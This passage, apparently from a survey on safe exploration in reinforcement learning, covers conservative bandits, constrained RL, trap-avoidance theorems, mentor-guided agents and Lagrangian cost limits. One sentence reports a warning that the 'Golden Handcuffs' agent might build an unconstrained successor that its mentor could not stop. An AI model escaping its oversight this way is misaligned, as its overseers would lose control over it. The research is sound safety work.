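μ(I₁) + … + μ(Iₜ) ≥ (1 − α)·μ(0)·t

The company's α is 0.1. The left side minus the right side is the learner's budget, which must never become negative. Each time the learner uses the baseline, it adds α·μ(0) to the budget, which it can then use for experiments. Because the formula uses averages, a run of bad luck does not count as a violation.

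Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, takes four steps in each round:

1. It calculates a range of plausible averages for each option from the results so far.
2. It picks the option with the highest upper limit, as UCB would.
3. It works out what the budget would be after trying that option, using the lower limit for every new option it has tried.
4. If the result is zero or more, it tries the option. Otherwise it uses the baseline.

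In the test problem, the baseline averages 0.5, one alternative averages 0.6 and three others average 0.4. With α = 0.1, each baseline round adds 0.05 to the budget. The lower limit for an untried option is 0, so the algorithm must accumulate 0.45 before trying one, which takes nine baseline rounds. With α = 0.02, it would take 49.

Suppose the option the learner tries in round ten is the one that averages 0.6. The true budget is then 0.60, but the learner can guarantee only zero, so it goes back to the baseline. Much of the reward lost to caution is lost because the learner can be safe without being able to prove it. As results accumulate, the lower limits rise, and the learner also recalculates the value of its past tries. Once the lower limit for the best option passes 0.45, using that option adds to the budget, and the learner no longer needs the baseline to build up budget for experiments.

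With high probability, the algorithm satisfies the constraint in every round and its cumulative regret is at most of order

√(nKL) + KL/(α·μ(0))

where L grows at most logarithmically with n. The first term is what ordinary UCB would lose, and the second is the extra regret from the constraint. Halving α doubles the second term. Since the first grows much faster with n, the constraint matters less and less as learning continues, unless α is so small that there is almost no budget for experiments.

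A simpler method uses only the baseline until the budget covers the worst loss that ordinary UCB could cause, and then runs UCB without restriction. If that loss were 300, the learner would need 300/(0.1 × 0.5) = 6,000 baseline rounds before its first experiment. In the test problem, these rounds would earn 600 less reward than the best option. The method's regret is of order √n/(α·μ(0)), so the constraint multiplies the main term instead of adding to it.

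Wu and colleagues also prove that any algorithm that meets the constraint has a regret of at least order K/(α·μ(0)) on some problem, so some extra loss is unavoidable. But their upper bound greatly overstates the extra loss. With their experimental settings, the detailed version of the bound gives an extra regret of about 5,400 over 10,000 rounds of the test problem, where no learner's regret can exceed 2,000. The bound is more useful for showing how the penalty depends on α than for predicting its size.

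In simulations, the average regret of Conservative UCB eventually came close to that of ordinary UCB, so the constraint delayed learning but did not lead to a permanently worse choice. The lower bound is the same if the constraint applies only at the end, but an algorithm that only had to meet it then did much better in the experiments because it could explore early.

A learner still needs to experiment even when it has a long history of data from the baseline. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) notes that this data may give good estimates only for the kinds of choice the baseline made. For example, a company can know exactly what its current website earns and still know little about what a different design would earn.

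*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) studies a harder version in which the learner shows a user two items and sees only which one the user prefers. If the learner fell back on the baseline alone, it would have to show the baseline against itself. The user would then pick either copy with equal probability, and the learner would learn nothing. The paper's algorithms instead pair the baseline with an informative alternative. They judge each pair by its better item, so any pair that includes the baseline counts as safe, even if the other item is poor.

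Deb and colleagues measured how much this protection increased regret over 10,000 rounds. In the first experiment, the learner had to keep its running total at 95% of the baseline's or higher. An unconstrained learner fell to 84% and stayed below the limit for about the first 100 rounds, or 1% of the total. The conservative learner never fell below 99%, but its total regret was 39% higher. In a second experiment, with a limit of 98%, the conservative learner had 2.69 times the regret of the unconstrained one. When they loosened that limit to 95% or less, the conservative learner did at least as well as the unconstrained one, so most of the added regret came from the strictness of the limit.

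A percentage limit lets the total shortfall keep growing, since 10% of a larger total is a larger loss. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) instead lets the expected total loss against the baseline grow only logarithmically. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) applies the percentage in every round, so doing better than required in earlier rounds does not permit a larger loss later.

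### Baselines in tasks with many states

Returning to the baseline is less reliable when actions change the state. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an experiment may leave the agent in a state the baseline would never have reached. A StarCraft player who loses half the army in an unusual attack cannot recover their usual win rate by switching back to the old plan halfway through the game. So before experimenting, the agent has to consider where the new policy might leave it as well as the reward it might earn.

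Garcelon and colleagues adapt UCRL2, an algorithm that learns a model of the task and follows the policy that would be best if every uncertain estimate turned out favourably. Their version, CUCRL2, also calculates how badly that policy and all earlier ones might have performed. It uses the new policy only if the running total would satisfy the constraint even in this pessimistic case, and otherwise follows the baseline. It also learns while following the baseline, because any observed step improves the model.

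Over T steps, the regret of CUCRL2 is of order √T, the same as for UCRL2. But the number of steps for which it may have to follow the baseline also grows with √T, whereas in a bandit problem it stays roughly constant. The proof requires that every policy eventually reaches every state, which rules out traps. Tasks that restart after a fixed number of steps are easier, because a bad episode cannot affect where the next one starts. The number of baseline episodes in these tasks grows only logarithmically. SMAC battles are close to this case, since each one starts with a full army.

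Garcelon and colleagues tested CUCRL2 on a stock-control task in which a manager decides each month how many items to order. The baseline earned an average of 0.565 per step, or 94% of the best possible 0.603. Over 70,000 steps, CUCRL2 first followed the baseline, then alternated between the baseline and new policies, and finally behaved like UCRL2. It satisfied the constraint throughout. UCRL2 learned faster but violated the constraint for much of the first 15,000 steps, especially when α was small.

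A learner can satisfy the constraint on the running total and still perform badly in some episodes. Suppose a StarCraft baseline wins 70% of its battles and α is 0.1. After 900 battles with the baseline, the learner may fall 900 × 0.07 = 63 wins behind it. The next 100 battles raise that allowance to 70, so the learner could lose all of them. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) rules this out by requiring the expected reward in every episode to stay close to the baseline's. With a 10% tolerance in every episode, each policy the StarCraft learner tries must have an expected win rate of at least 63%. The learner could not practice a tactic for 100 battles if it loses until the agents have mastered it, even if it would eventually win 95%. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) bounds cumulative regret under a different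 constraint, in which the learner must also keep a separate cost below a limit.

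## When a mistake during learning cannot be undone

The guarantees in the previous section assume that a learner can make a bad choice, see the result and choose better next time. They do not apply when a mistake prevents the learner from trying again, as when a robot falls off a cliff.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a minimal example with two actions. In one world, action a gives a reward of 1 on every step, and action b leads to a trap where the reward is 0 forever. In another world, the effects of a and b are swapped. An agent that does not know which world it is in can find out only by risking the trap. If it chooses action a first with probability p, its expected regret over T steps is about (1 − p)T in the first world and pT in the second, so it is at least about T/2 in one of them. More experience cannot help, because the agent learns which action is bad only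 after its first choice, when it may already be in the trap.

Researchers usually avoid this problem by assuming that the task has no traps, as Garcelon and colleagues did, or that it restarts after each episode. Another approach is to compare the agent with the best policy starting from the agent's current state. An agent in the trap then accumulates no further regret, since the best policy would also earn 0 there. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed for low regret in sufficiently general trap-free tasks eventually enter every trap they encounter.

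Low average regret is a weak safeguard, even when regret is counted from the start. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) observe in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that average regret can fall to zero while the number of costly mistakes keeps growing. Their stricter goal is for the agent's total extra chance of catastrophe, compared with that of a human or program it can ask for help, to go to zero as the task gets longer.

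### The arithmetic of survival

The chance of surviving all of training is the product of the chances of surviving each episode. If each episode carries a 0.1% chance of ruin, an agent has a 90.5% chance of surviving 100 episodes (0.999¹⁰⁰) but about a 13.5% chance of surviving 2,000 (0.999²⁰⁰⁰). To have a 95% chance of surviving all 2,000, it would need a risk of about 1 in 39,000 per episode.

Irreversible mistakes change the break-even calculation. In the earlier example, the slower learner (95% wins after 2,000 battles) caught up with the cautious one (70% after 100) after 6,640 battles. Suppose the same success rates applied to a robot that has a 0.1% chance of destroying itself in each training episode and none afterwards. Multiplied by the chance that the robot survives training, the slower learner's expected success rate is 0.95 × 0.135, or 13%, and the cautious learner's is 0.7 ×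 0.905, or 63%. The slower learner never catches up. It can do so only if the risk per training episode is below about 1 in 6,200.

Ruin can be certain in the long run even if the risk shrinks over time. Suppose the chance of ruin in episode t is 1/(t + 1). The average risk per episode falls towards zero, but so does the chance of surviving T episodes, which is 1/(T + 1). If the chance of ruin is 1/(t + 1)² instead, the agent survives forever with probability one half. The risks add up without limit in the first case but to about 0.64 in the second. An agent that never stops exploring therefore has to make its exploration safer quickly enough to keep the sum finite.

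### Why thorough exploration ends in destruction

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) show in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that some agents cannot do this. They consider agents that must eventually act optimally in every computable environment, meaning any environment whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. These include environments with traps, hidden information and rules that change over time.

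Let V(π, hₜ) be the expected discounted future reward of policy π after the history hₜ, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let V*(hₜ) be the highest value that any policy could achieve after the same history. There are two standards:

- strong asymptotic optimality: the gap V*(hₜ) − V(π, hₜ) goes to 0 as t grows
- weak asymptotic optimality: the average of this gap over the first t steps goes to 0

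Strong and weak optimality must each hold with probability 1 in every computable environment. In a bandit problem whose two options succeed with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, a strongly optimal agent's chance of picking the better option has to approach 1. A weakly optimal agent can keep picking the worse option occasionally forever, as long as the share of those picks approaches zero.

Both terms of the gap start from the agent's actual history. If a robot has lost its arms, V* is the value of the best policy for a robot without arms, and the robot is "optimal" once it follows that policy. Asymptotic optimality is therefore a much weaker requirement than low regret, which compares the agent with what it could have achieved from the beginning, but it is still enough to doom the agent.

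The proof makes two assumptions about the true environment. The first, which Cohen and colleagues call No Heaven, is that no sequence of actions leads to near-maximal reward forever. An agent that found such a sequence could stop exploring. The second is that some recognisable situation occurs infinitely often, and that following a fixed k-step plan from it destroys the agent with probability at least ε > 0. For weakly optimal agents, the situation must make up a positive fraction of all steps.

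Suppose a robot passes the top of a staircase every day. It has thrown itself down the stairs n times, with poor results, and never does so again. A second computable environment fits everything the robot has seen, but there the next jump brings maximal reward forever. In that environment, the robot passes up this reward every day, so its value never approaches the optimum. An agent that becomes optimal in every computable environment must therefore jump again. The same argument works for every n, so such an agent jumps infinitely many times.

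If each jump has a 0.1% chance of destroying the robot, its chance of surviving 10,000 jumps is about 1 in 22,000, and its chance of surviving an unlimited number is zero. It can avoid eventual destruction only if the jumps eventually stop. Cohen and colleagues call an agent that can no longer reach its own destruction incapacitated, because almost anything that can act freely in the real world has some means of destroying itself.

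The theorem gives no timescale for destruction, and it depends heavily on requiring the agent to succeed in *every* computable environment. An engineer who is sure that falling downstairs never leads to paradise can exclude the environments where it does, and the robot then has no reason to keep jumping. But the engineer has to know which actions to exclude, and the agent loses its guarantee wherever the engineer is wrong.

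### An agent that stops exploring

A Bayes-optimal agent starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each environment it might be in. It updates these probabilities as it learns and follows the policy with the highest expected reward, so it naturally gives up on unpromising experiments. The best-known idealised example is AIXI, whose prior covers all computable environments and favours simple ones. AIXI may decide that further exploration is not worth the risk, which Cohen and colleagues call reasonable in light of their theorem.

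They illustrate this with a choice between two actions. Action 0 always pays 0.5. Action 1 pays 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that it will never pay. The discount factor is 0.9. At the start, there is a 25% chance that action 1 already pays, so trying it once and returning to action 0 if it fails has a value of 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it.

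Now suppose the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that action 1 will never give a reward rises to 102/103. Another try is worth at most about 0.455, even if the agent assumes the best about the remaining 1/103, so it settles for action 0. If action 1 starts giving rewards at step 150, the agent will never find out and will get half the reward it could from then on. A single wasted step is enough to end the search, even though nothing in this example is dangerous.

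An agent may be rational to stop exploring given its prior, but that prior may describe the world poorly. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) makes this point about AIXI, which may stop exploring too soon and may either avoid traps or enter them, depending on its prior.

Leike and Hutter (2015) describe an extreme case in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. For any computable policy, they build what they call a dogmatic prior, which gives most of its weight to a world that behaves normally while the agent follows that policy but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. Because the agent never deviates, it never sees any evidence against this belief.

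In one version, the agent gives this world a probability of about 91%. Deviating from the chosen policy is then worth at most 0.09, so the agent sticks to that policy as long as it expects it to earn more than 0.1. This extreme form of the cautious learner would keep a policy worth 0.2 even if another was worth 1.

### Asking a mentor

An agent can learn about dangerous actions without trying them if someone else already knows which ones to avoid. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which sometimes lets a mentor choose its actions and otherwise follows the policy that looks best under its current beliefs. It defers more often when it expects to learn more from watching the mentor. It starts with a finite amount to learn, so its chance of deferring falls to zero. They prove that, in the limit, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position.

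The test of Mentee used a 10 × 10 grid containing traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It also earned more than its mentor, while deferring to it on only 6.7% of steps. A mentor that moves at random is easy to beat, but the result shows that a mentor can be useful without being good at the task. The proof covers only the safety of exploration, so Mentee could still destroy itself while following a policy that it wrongly estimates to be good.

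Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning gives a stronger guarantee in a simpler setting. On each step, the agent either acts or delegates to an advisor, watches what the advisor does and sees what happens. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and how the advisor behaves. It works as follows:

1. At the start of each interval, it picks a hypothesis by Thompson sampling and adopts the best policy for it.
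2. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list.
3. If so, it takes the action. If even one hypothesis says the advisor never would, it delegates.
4. It updates its beliefs after every step and drops any hypothesis whose probability has become very low.

The proof assumes that the advisor never takes an action that destroys long-term value, and that in every state it takes a long-run optimal action with at least some small probability. The advisor can otherwise perform poorly. For example, consider an agent with three actions, where one is a trap, another gives a reward of 0 and the third gives a reward of 1. The agent doesn't know which action is which. An advisor that picks equally between the two safe actions gets an average reward of 0.5 per step. The agent needs to delegate only until it sees the action that gives a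 reward of 1, which takes two delegations on average. It can then get that reward on every step.

For a discount factor γ, the agent effectively plans over about 1/(1 − γ) steps. Kosoy proves that regret against the *optimal* policy grows in proportion to this horizon raised to the power 3/4, and the number of delegations to the power 1/4. A horizon 10,000 times longer multiplies the regret bound by 1,000 and the delegations by only 10, so the average loss per step falls to a tenth.

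The advisor must never make a fatal mistake, which is a hard requirement for a human to meet. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which presents an earlier version of the idea, allows the advisor some chance of falling into a trap, but that chance must shrink rapidly as the planning horizon grows. A longer task therefore needs a more careful advisor, which is consistent with the survival arithmetic.

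Kosoy's agent also needs a finite number of states, whereas a real robot may never see exactly the same situation twice. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) handles this by assuming that what the mentor does in one state is nearly as good in similar states. The agent asks for help whenever the current state is too far from the relevant ones it has already asked about. The paper compares the agent's reward with what the mentor would have earned on a separate run from the same starting state, so an agent that enters a trap keeps falling further behind the mentor.

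Both regret and the number of questions grow more slowly than the number of steps, T, but only slightly more slowly when describing a state takes many numbers. If it takes n numbers, the bounds grow roughly as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor, the bound on average regret per step falls to 3% of its initial size after a million steps when n is 1, but only to 53% when n is 10. The agent also needs a perfect way to measure how similar two states are.

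Some such assumptions are unavoidable. Plaut and colleagues proved in 2024 that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, an agent that asks for help less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor always avoids one. Their positive result applies when the mentor's policy belongs to a family that the agent could learn in an ordinary task with no catastrophes.

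### The Golden Handcuffs agent

Ebtekar and Cohen's agent has one or more mentors and uses pessimism to decide when it needs them. Its true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number that the designer chooses. The agent only receives rewards of 0 or more, so it learns to expect them in familiar situations. In a new situation, it can't rule out receiving −L forever. If it assigns this outcome probability p, its predicted value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. When L is 999, a probability of just 0.2% brings the predicted value down to −1 or lower. If the worst possible reward were 0, the same probability would lower the value by at most 0.002.

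The agent usually follows the policy that is best under its prior. It gives way to a mentor in two cases:

- When the best value it can predict is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the next action.
- At step t, with probability t^(−1/3), a randomly chosen mentor takes over for (ln t)/(6(1 − γ)) steps.

The first rule is for safety. The second lets the agent learn how well the mentors' policies work, since its pessimism would discourage it from exploring.

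The expected number of safety interventions is at most L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w), where w is the prior probability of the true environment. This bound does not grow with how long the agent runs. The random takeovers never stop, but their share of the steps falls to zero, slowly with these settings. If γ is 0.99, a mentor is still in control about 70% of the time around the millionth step and about 26% around the billionth.

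Ebtekar and Cohen prove a bound on the agent's regret against its best mentor. They count the steps, among the first T, at which the best mentor would do better than the agent by ε or more. For any ε above zero, this count grows more slowly than T^(2/3+ε), so the share of such steps approaches zero. The bound covers only mentors that the agent picks with a non-negligible probability. Like asymptotic optimality, it compares performance from the agent's current history onward, so it does not count damage already done. An agent stuck in a trap would do as well as the mentor because the mentor would be stuck in the same trap.

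Safety therefore needs a separate theorem. Let E be an event that a computer program can recognise, and let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that does so. If L is at least 2^(K+C), where C is a fixed constant, the agent's own policy never causes E before a mentor has. This is because if E has a short description, so does a world in which everything turns terrible the first time E happens. The agent's prior gives simple worlds substantial weight, so when L is large enough, the predicted value of causing E drops below −1.

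The protection is strongest for catastrophes that are simple to describe. Each extra bit in the description doubles the L that the theorem requires. A larger L also weakens the performance guarantee, because the bound on the agent's squared shortfalls contains terms that grow at least as fast as L². Ten extra bits multiply L by about 1,000 and those terms by at least a million.

Both theorems assume that the prior includes the true environment. The performance theorem also requires that true rewards are never negative. The safety theorem protects against a catastrophe only if the mentors never cause it, even when they take over in situations they would not have got into themselves. The agent cannot be computed exactly, and Ebtekar and Cohen say that experiments are needed to test whether a practical version can balance safety against performance. They also warn that the agent might build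 a successor without the handcuffs, and that a mentor might be unable to stop it.

### How the mentor limits the final policy

A mentor who succeeds 70% of the time limits these agents differently. The 2025 agent of Plaut and colleagues learns only from the mentor's choices and never uses rewards, so it cannot discover that another policy succeeds 95% of the time. Mentee uses rewards and can outperform its mentor, as it did on the grid, but it is guaranteed only to reach the mentor's level.

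For Kosoy's agent, the limit depends on which actions the advisor takes. An advisor that succeeds 70% of the time is good enough if, in every state, it sometimes takes the best action. The agent can then combine those actions into a policy that the advisor never follows from start to finish. If the best policy needs an action that the advisor never takes, the agent has no safe way to learn that action, and the guarantee no longer applies.

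Golden Handcuffs can also do better than its mentors, but it does not distinguish good surprises from bad ones. If a 95% success rate requires a simple, recognisable event that no mentor causes, a large enough L prevents the agent from causing it, even if the event is harmless. Ebtekar and Cohen accept that this may rule out superhuman results. They suggest more capable or adventurous mentors as a partial remedy, provided someone can show that those mentors are safe.

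Whether such a limit is worth accepting depends on how risky it is to learn without a mentor. For the robot with a 0.1% chance of ruin per training episode, a safe agent that matches a mentor with a 70% success rate is far better than an unguided learner whose expected success rate after training is 13%. In a task that restarts after every failure, the same limit would permanently lower the success rate by 25 percentage points without preventing any ruin.

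## Penalties, cost limits and schedules in the training objective

In tasks where an agent can start again after a failure, its designer can allow some failures and use the training objective to influence how many. The objective is the quantity that the learner tries to maximise. Let J_R(π) be the expected return of a policy π, and J_C(π) its expected cost per episode. Designers mostly choose among three forms:

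- fixed price: maximise J_R(π) − λ·J_C(π)
- cost limit: maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d
- schedule: use either of these, but change λ or d during training

The penalty weight, λ, is how much return is worth giving up to avoid one unit of cost. The cost limit, d, is the highest expected cost per episode that a policy may have. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of states, actions and rewards, and adding a cost limit makes it a constrained Markov decision process.

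A price and a limit can lead to different choices. Suppose a warehouse robot has three policies:

| Policy | Deliveries per day | Collisions per day |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 90 | 5 |
| Medium | 80 | 3 |
| Slow | 50 | 2 |

If avoiding a collision is worth less than 5 deliveries, the fast policy is best. Between 5 and 30 deliveries the medium policy is best, and above 30 the slow one is. If the designer instead limits collisions to an average of four a day, the robot does best by using the fast policy on half its days and the medium policy on the rest, which averages 85 deliveries and four collisions a day. No fixed penalty reliably produces this mixture. The robot always uses the fast policy at a penalty of 4.9 deliveries per collision and never uses it at 5.1, while at exactly 5 every mixture of the fast and medium policies is equally good.

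### Setting a fixed price

If the penalty for entering an unsafe state is too small, an agent can score best by entering it. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that loses 1 point per step. Its goal is two steps away, and an unsafe state that also ends the episode is one step away. If the agent loses only the usual 1 point for entering the unsafe state, it does best by going straight there, because it would lose 2 points by going to the goal. The goal becomes the better choice only when the agent loses more than 2 points for entering the unsafe state.

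They derive a general formula for a penalty large enough to make the optimal policy as safe as possible:

(R_max − R_min) × D/C

R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest ordinary rewards. D is the longest average time any policy takes to end an episode. C measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of ending safely, and it falls as the effects of actions become more random. In the example, the formula gives (0 + 1) × 2/1 = 2.

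The formula applies to the optimal policy, which the learner still has to find. In a grid world with lava, where a quarter of the agent's moves were random, small penalties led to unsafe policies, while large ones slowed convergence. A penalty that is right for the final policy can therefore still make training longer than necessary.

### A price that follows a limit

Most designers find it easier to name an acceptable amount of harm than a price for it. Lagrangian methods start from a cost limit and let the learner find the price, which is then called a Lagrange multiplier. They look for a policy that maximises

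J_R(π) − λ·(J_C(π) − d)

while adjusting λ, which can never be negative. Each round has three steps:

1. The agent runs its current policy and measures the average cost per episode.
2. The algorithm changes the policy to raise return minus λ times cost.
3. It updates the price: new λ = max(λ + η·(average cost − d), 0).

The Lagrange multiplier rises when cost is above the limit and falls when cost is below it, and the step size η sets how fast it changes. SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, part of a software library's documentation, gives example settings with a limit of 25, a starting multiplier of 0.001 and a step size of 0.035. The table applies the formula to these settings for four costs. The first cost, 50, is also from the documentation, and the other three are invented.

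| Update | Average cost | Cost minus limit | Change in price | New price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 25 | +0.875 | 0.876 |
| 2 | 40 | 15 | +0.525 | 1.401 |
| 3 | 20 | −5 | −0.175 | 1.226 |
| 4 | 10 | −15 | −0.525 | 0.701 |

SafePO divides the combined score by 1 + λ, where λ is the penalty coefficient on cost, so the weights on reward and cost always add up to one. The weight on cost starts at 0.1% and rises to 47% after the first update and 58% after the second. By the third update the policy is within the limit, but λ is still higher than it was after the first. The learner therefore keeps reducing cost until it reaches 10, well below the limit. As λ falls, cost can rise above the limit again.

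Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, traced the violations during training to this kind of overshoot. Under the standard update, the Lagrange multiplier, which sets the weight of the penalty, is slow to change direction because it reflects the sum of all past excesses. They added a term for the current excess and another for how fast cost is rising, as in the PID controllers that engineers use to regulate machines. With a weight of 0.02 on the current excess and the same costs as in the table, the multiplier rises sooner, to 1.38 instead of 0.88 after the first update, and falls sooner, to 0.40 instead of 0.70 after the fourth.

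### Why a limit on the policy does not limit training cost

A constrained Markov decision process specifies which policies are acceptable, but not how much harm the agent may do before it finds one. Suppose two learners train for 1,000 episodes with a cost limit of 25 per episode, and their final policies satisfy the limit equally well. One averages 25 throughout, for a total training cost of 25,000, while the other averages 200 for the first 500 episodes and 25 afterwards, for a total of 112,500.

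The excess follows from the update rule. In the table, the four costs add up to 120, which is 20 more than four times the limit, and the penalty multiplier rose by 0.035 × 20, or 0.7. As long as the multiplier stays above zero, the total excess equals the rise in the multiplier divided by the step size η. If keeping the policy within its limit takes a multiplier of 0.7, a learner with a step size of 0.035 exceeds the limit by a total of 20 before reaching that value. With a step size of 0.0035, it exceeds the limit by 200. When each update covers 100 episodes, both totals are 100 times larger.

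The standard convergence proof needs the Lagrange multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, according to *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025). This calls for a small step size, although a larger one would seem to solve the problem above. According to *Lagrangian Methods*, in the documentation for another library, OmniSafe, a large step size or initial multiplier can lead to low reward, and small values can lead to constraint violations.

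The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the same two failures when the penalty weight reacts too slowly or too aggressively. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) replaces the PID controller with one that also estimates disturbances and compensates for them, which reduced oscillation in simulation. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) instead raises the penalty progressively and rewards the agent for staying inside the limit before it gets close to the boundary.

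Spoor and colleagues tested how much the choice of rule for updating the penalty weight matters. On eight simulated robot tasks, they trained policies at 25 fixed penalty weights between 0.1 and 10 and plotted return against cost. They then compared the best fixed weight with the standard update and with a PID update with its rate-of-change term switched off. Neither automatic rule was consistently better.

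The effect of a tighter limit also varied by task. On a task where a robot drives to a goal among hazards, tightening the limit from 25 to 10 cut the return under the standard update from 22.8 to 6.6. On a task where the robot drives in a circle, the return stayed at about 42. With the limit at 10, the PID update kept a return of 22.3 on the goal task only by incurring a cost of 27.5, nearly three times the limit. On the circle task with a limit of 25, PID had the highest return and stayed within the limit. All these figures are averages over the last 5% of training, so they describe the final policies and leave out the harm done earlier.

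### How early penalties make a learner too cautious

Spoor and colleagues' curves show the return that a particular algorithm achieved at each cost. A better learner might achieve a higher return at the same cost, because a low return can also come from a failure to learn.

A robot can either stay where it is and earn nothing or try to cross a narrow bridge, earning 10 points if it crosses and losing 10 if it falls. A beginner falls 80% of the time, so an attempt is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 10 = −6 points on average. With practice, the robot would fall only 10% of the time, and an attempt would be worth 8. But a robot that always chooses the action it estimates to be best stops trying after a few falls and never gets that practice. Raising the penalty for falling to 50 points makes an attempt worth −38 to a beginner, although it would still be worth 4 to a skilled robot.

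Even if the penalty describes the harm correctly, the learner's estimate of an option depends on its current skill, and the learner stops collecting the experience that would change that estimate. In a bandit problem, a low-regret learner can also abandon a good option after bad luck, but there the option does not improve with practice.

A neural network that estimates values for many states may lower its estimates for a whole region of states after a few failures in one part of it. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar problem in methods that learn a separate penalty weight for each state, where the network can penalise safe states just because they are near a hazard.

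In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) demonstrated over-caution in Island Navigation, a small grid world where an agent has to reach a goal without entering water. Entering water brings a penalty and ends the episode, and only reaching the goal brings a reward. They made four versions with different starting points, goals and water cells, and chose one at random for each episode so the agent could not simply memorise a route.

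The agents learned with DQN, an algorithm in which a neural network estimates the value of each action from an image of the grid. The standard agent explored at first, but soon gave low values to every state, whether or not there was water nearby. It then moved back and forth between two or three cells near the start until the episode timed out after 100 steps. This kept it out of the water but prevented it from consistently reaching the goal.

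A second agent had the same rewards and penalties but also received the distance from each cell to the nearest water. It learned to give low values to cells next to water and high values to cells three steps away, kept exploring and found an optimal policy. That policy was also available to the first agent, which could therefore have avoided the water and still performed well at the end of training.

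### Learning how far away danger is

The second agent got its information for free, which is rarely possible outside a toy example. Mani and colleagues therefore built a method that learns something similar during training:

1. After each episode, it labels every state with the number of steps until the agent reached an unsafe one. If the agent never did, the label is a fixed maximum.
2. A separate network learns to predict the probability of each label from the state.
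3. The agent receives these probabilities alongside its usual observations.

For example, if a robot collides on step 20, the state on step 17 gets the label 3. If half the visits to similar states ended in a collision three steps later and half stayed safe, the network should put about half its probability on 3 and half on the maximum. The method lets the agent distinguish dangerous states from safe ones, so a few bad experiences need not lower its estimates everywhere. It never blocks an action or changes the penalty.

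They added this method to four existing algorithms and tested them on SafeMetaDrive, a driving simulator in which each collision adds to the cost. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) tries to keep every policy within the cost limit. TRPO-PID uses a PID controller to adjust the weight of the penalty on cost, SauteRL shows the agent how much of its cost budget remains, and CRPO switches between raising reward and reducing cost.

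| Algorithm | Success rate: original | Success rate: with safety information | Training cost: original | Training cost: with safety information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.088 | 0.47 | 2,715 | 1,997 |
| TRPO-PID | 0.076 | 0.12 | 2,471 | 2,001 |
| SauteRL | 0.08 | 0.15 | 10,170 | 8,682 |
| CRPO | 0.22 | 0.53 | 2,966 | 2,889 |

CPO's success rate rose more than fivefold, while its training cost fell by 26%. The improved success rate had a standard deviation of 0.34 across five runs, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The fall in cost is clearer, since the standard deviations were 366 before and 151 after. CRPO's success rate more than doubled, but its training cost hardly changed.

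CPO improved in the same way on a task where a robot hand has to turn a pen without dropping it. Drops during training fell from 6,667 to 4,797, and the final return rose from 4,154 to 7,176.

Mani and colleagues also plotted the trade-off on the pen task and on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. Each point is one safety setting, with the total cost during learning on the horizontal axis and the final policy's return on the vertical axis. They varied CPO's cost limit and the initial penalty weight of a Lagrangian algorithm. Stricter settings reduced both the number of failures and the final return for every algorithm. But CPO with the safety information reached a higher return for a given training cost, and the information helped more at stricter settings.

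The trade-off remained, but part of the return that ordinary CPO seemed to give up for safety was lost because it failed to learn. An operator who saw only CPO's original curve would overestimate the harm needed to reach a given final return, since a better learner could have reached it with less.

The benefit depended on what the extra network predicted and which policies it learned from. Predicting the chance of harm under the current policy alone did not help, since CPO already estimates that. Predicting a distribution over the number of steps until harm helped somewhat when the network learned only from the current policy, and more when it also learned from earlier ones. The gain was especially large when the robot worked from images. With a colour camera, CPO's return on the goal task rose from 2.54 to 8.13, compared with a rise from 6.45 to 11.63 with a laser sensor.

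Counting steps can also mislead an agent. The entrance to a long one-way track that ends in disaster is extremely dangerous, but the method may represent it as safe because the disaster is many steps away.

### Limits that start loose and tighten

A designer can also try to prevent early over-caution by changing the limit during training. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2024), in *Relaxed Exploration Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, studied tasks where training is less dangerous than the real job. Their example is rescue workers who can survive three minutes in freezing water but can practise for fifteen in warmer water. The limit falls from the practice value d_t to the final value d_d, linearly in the simplest version.

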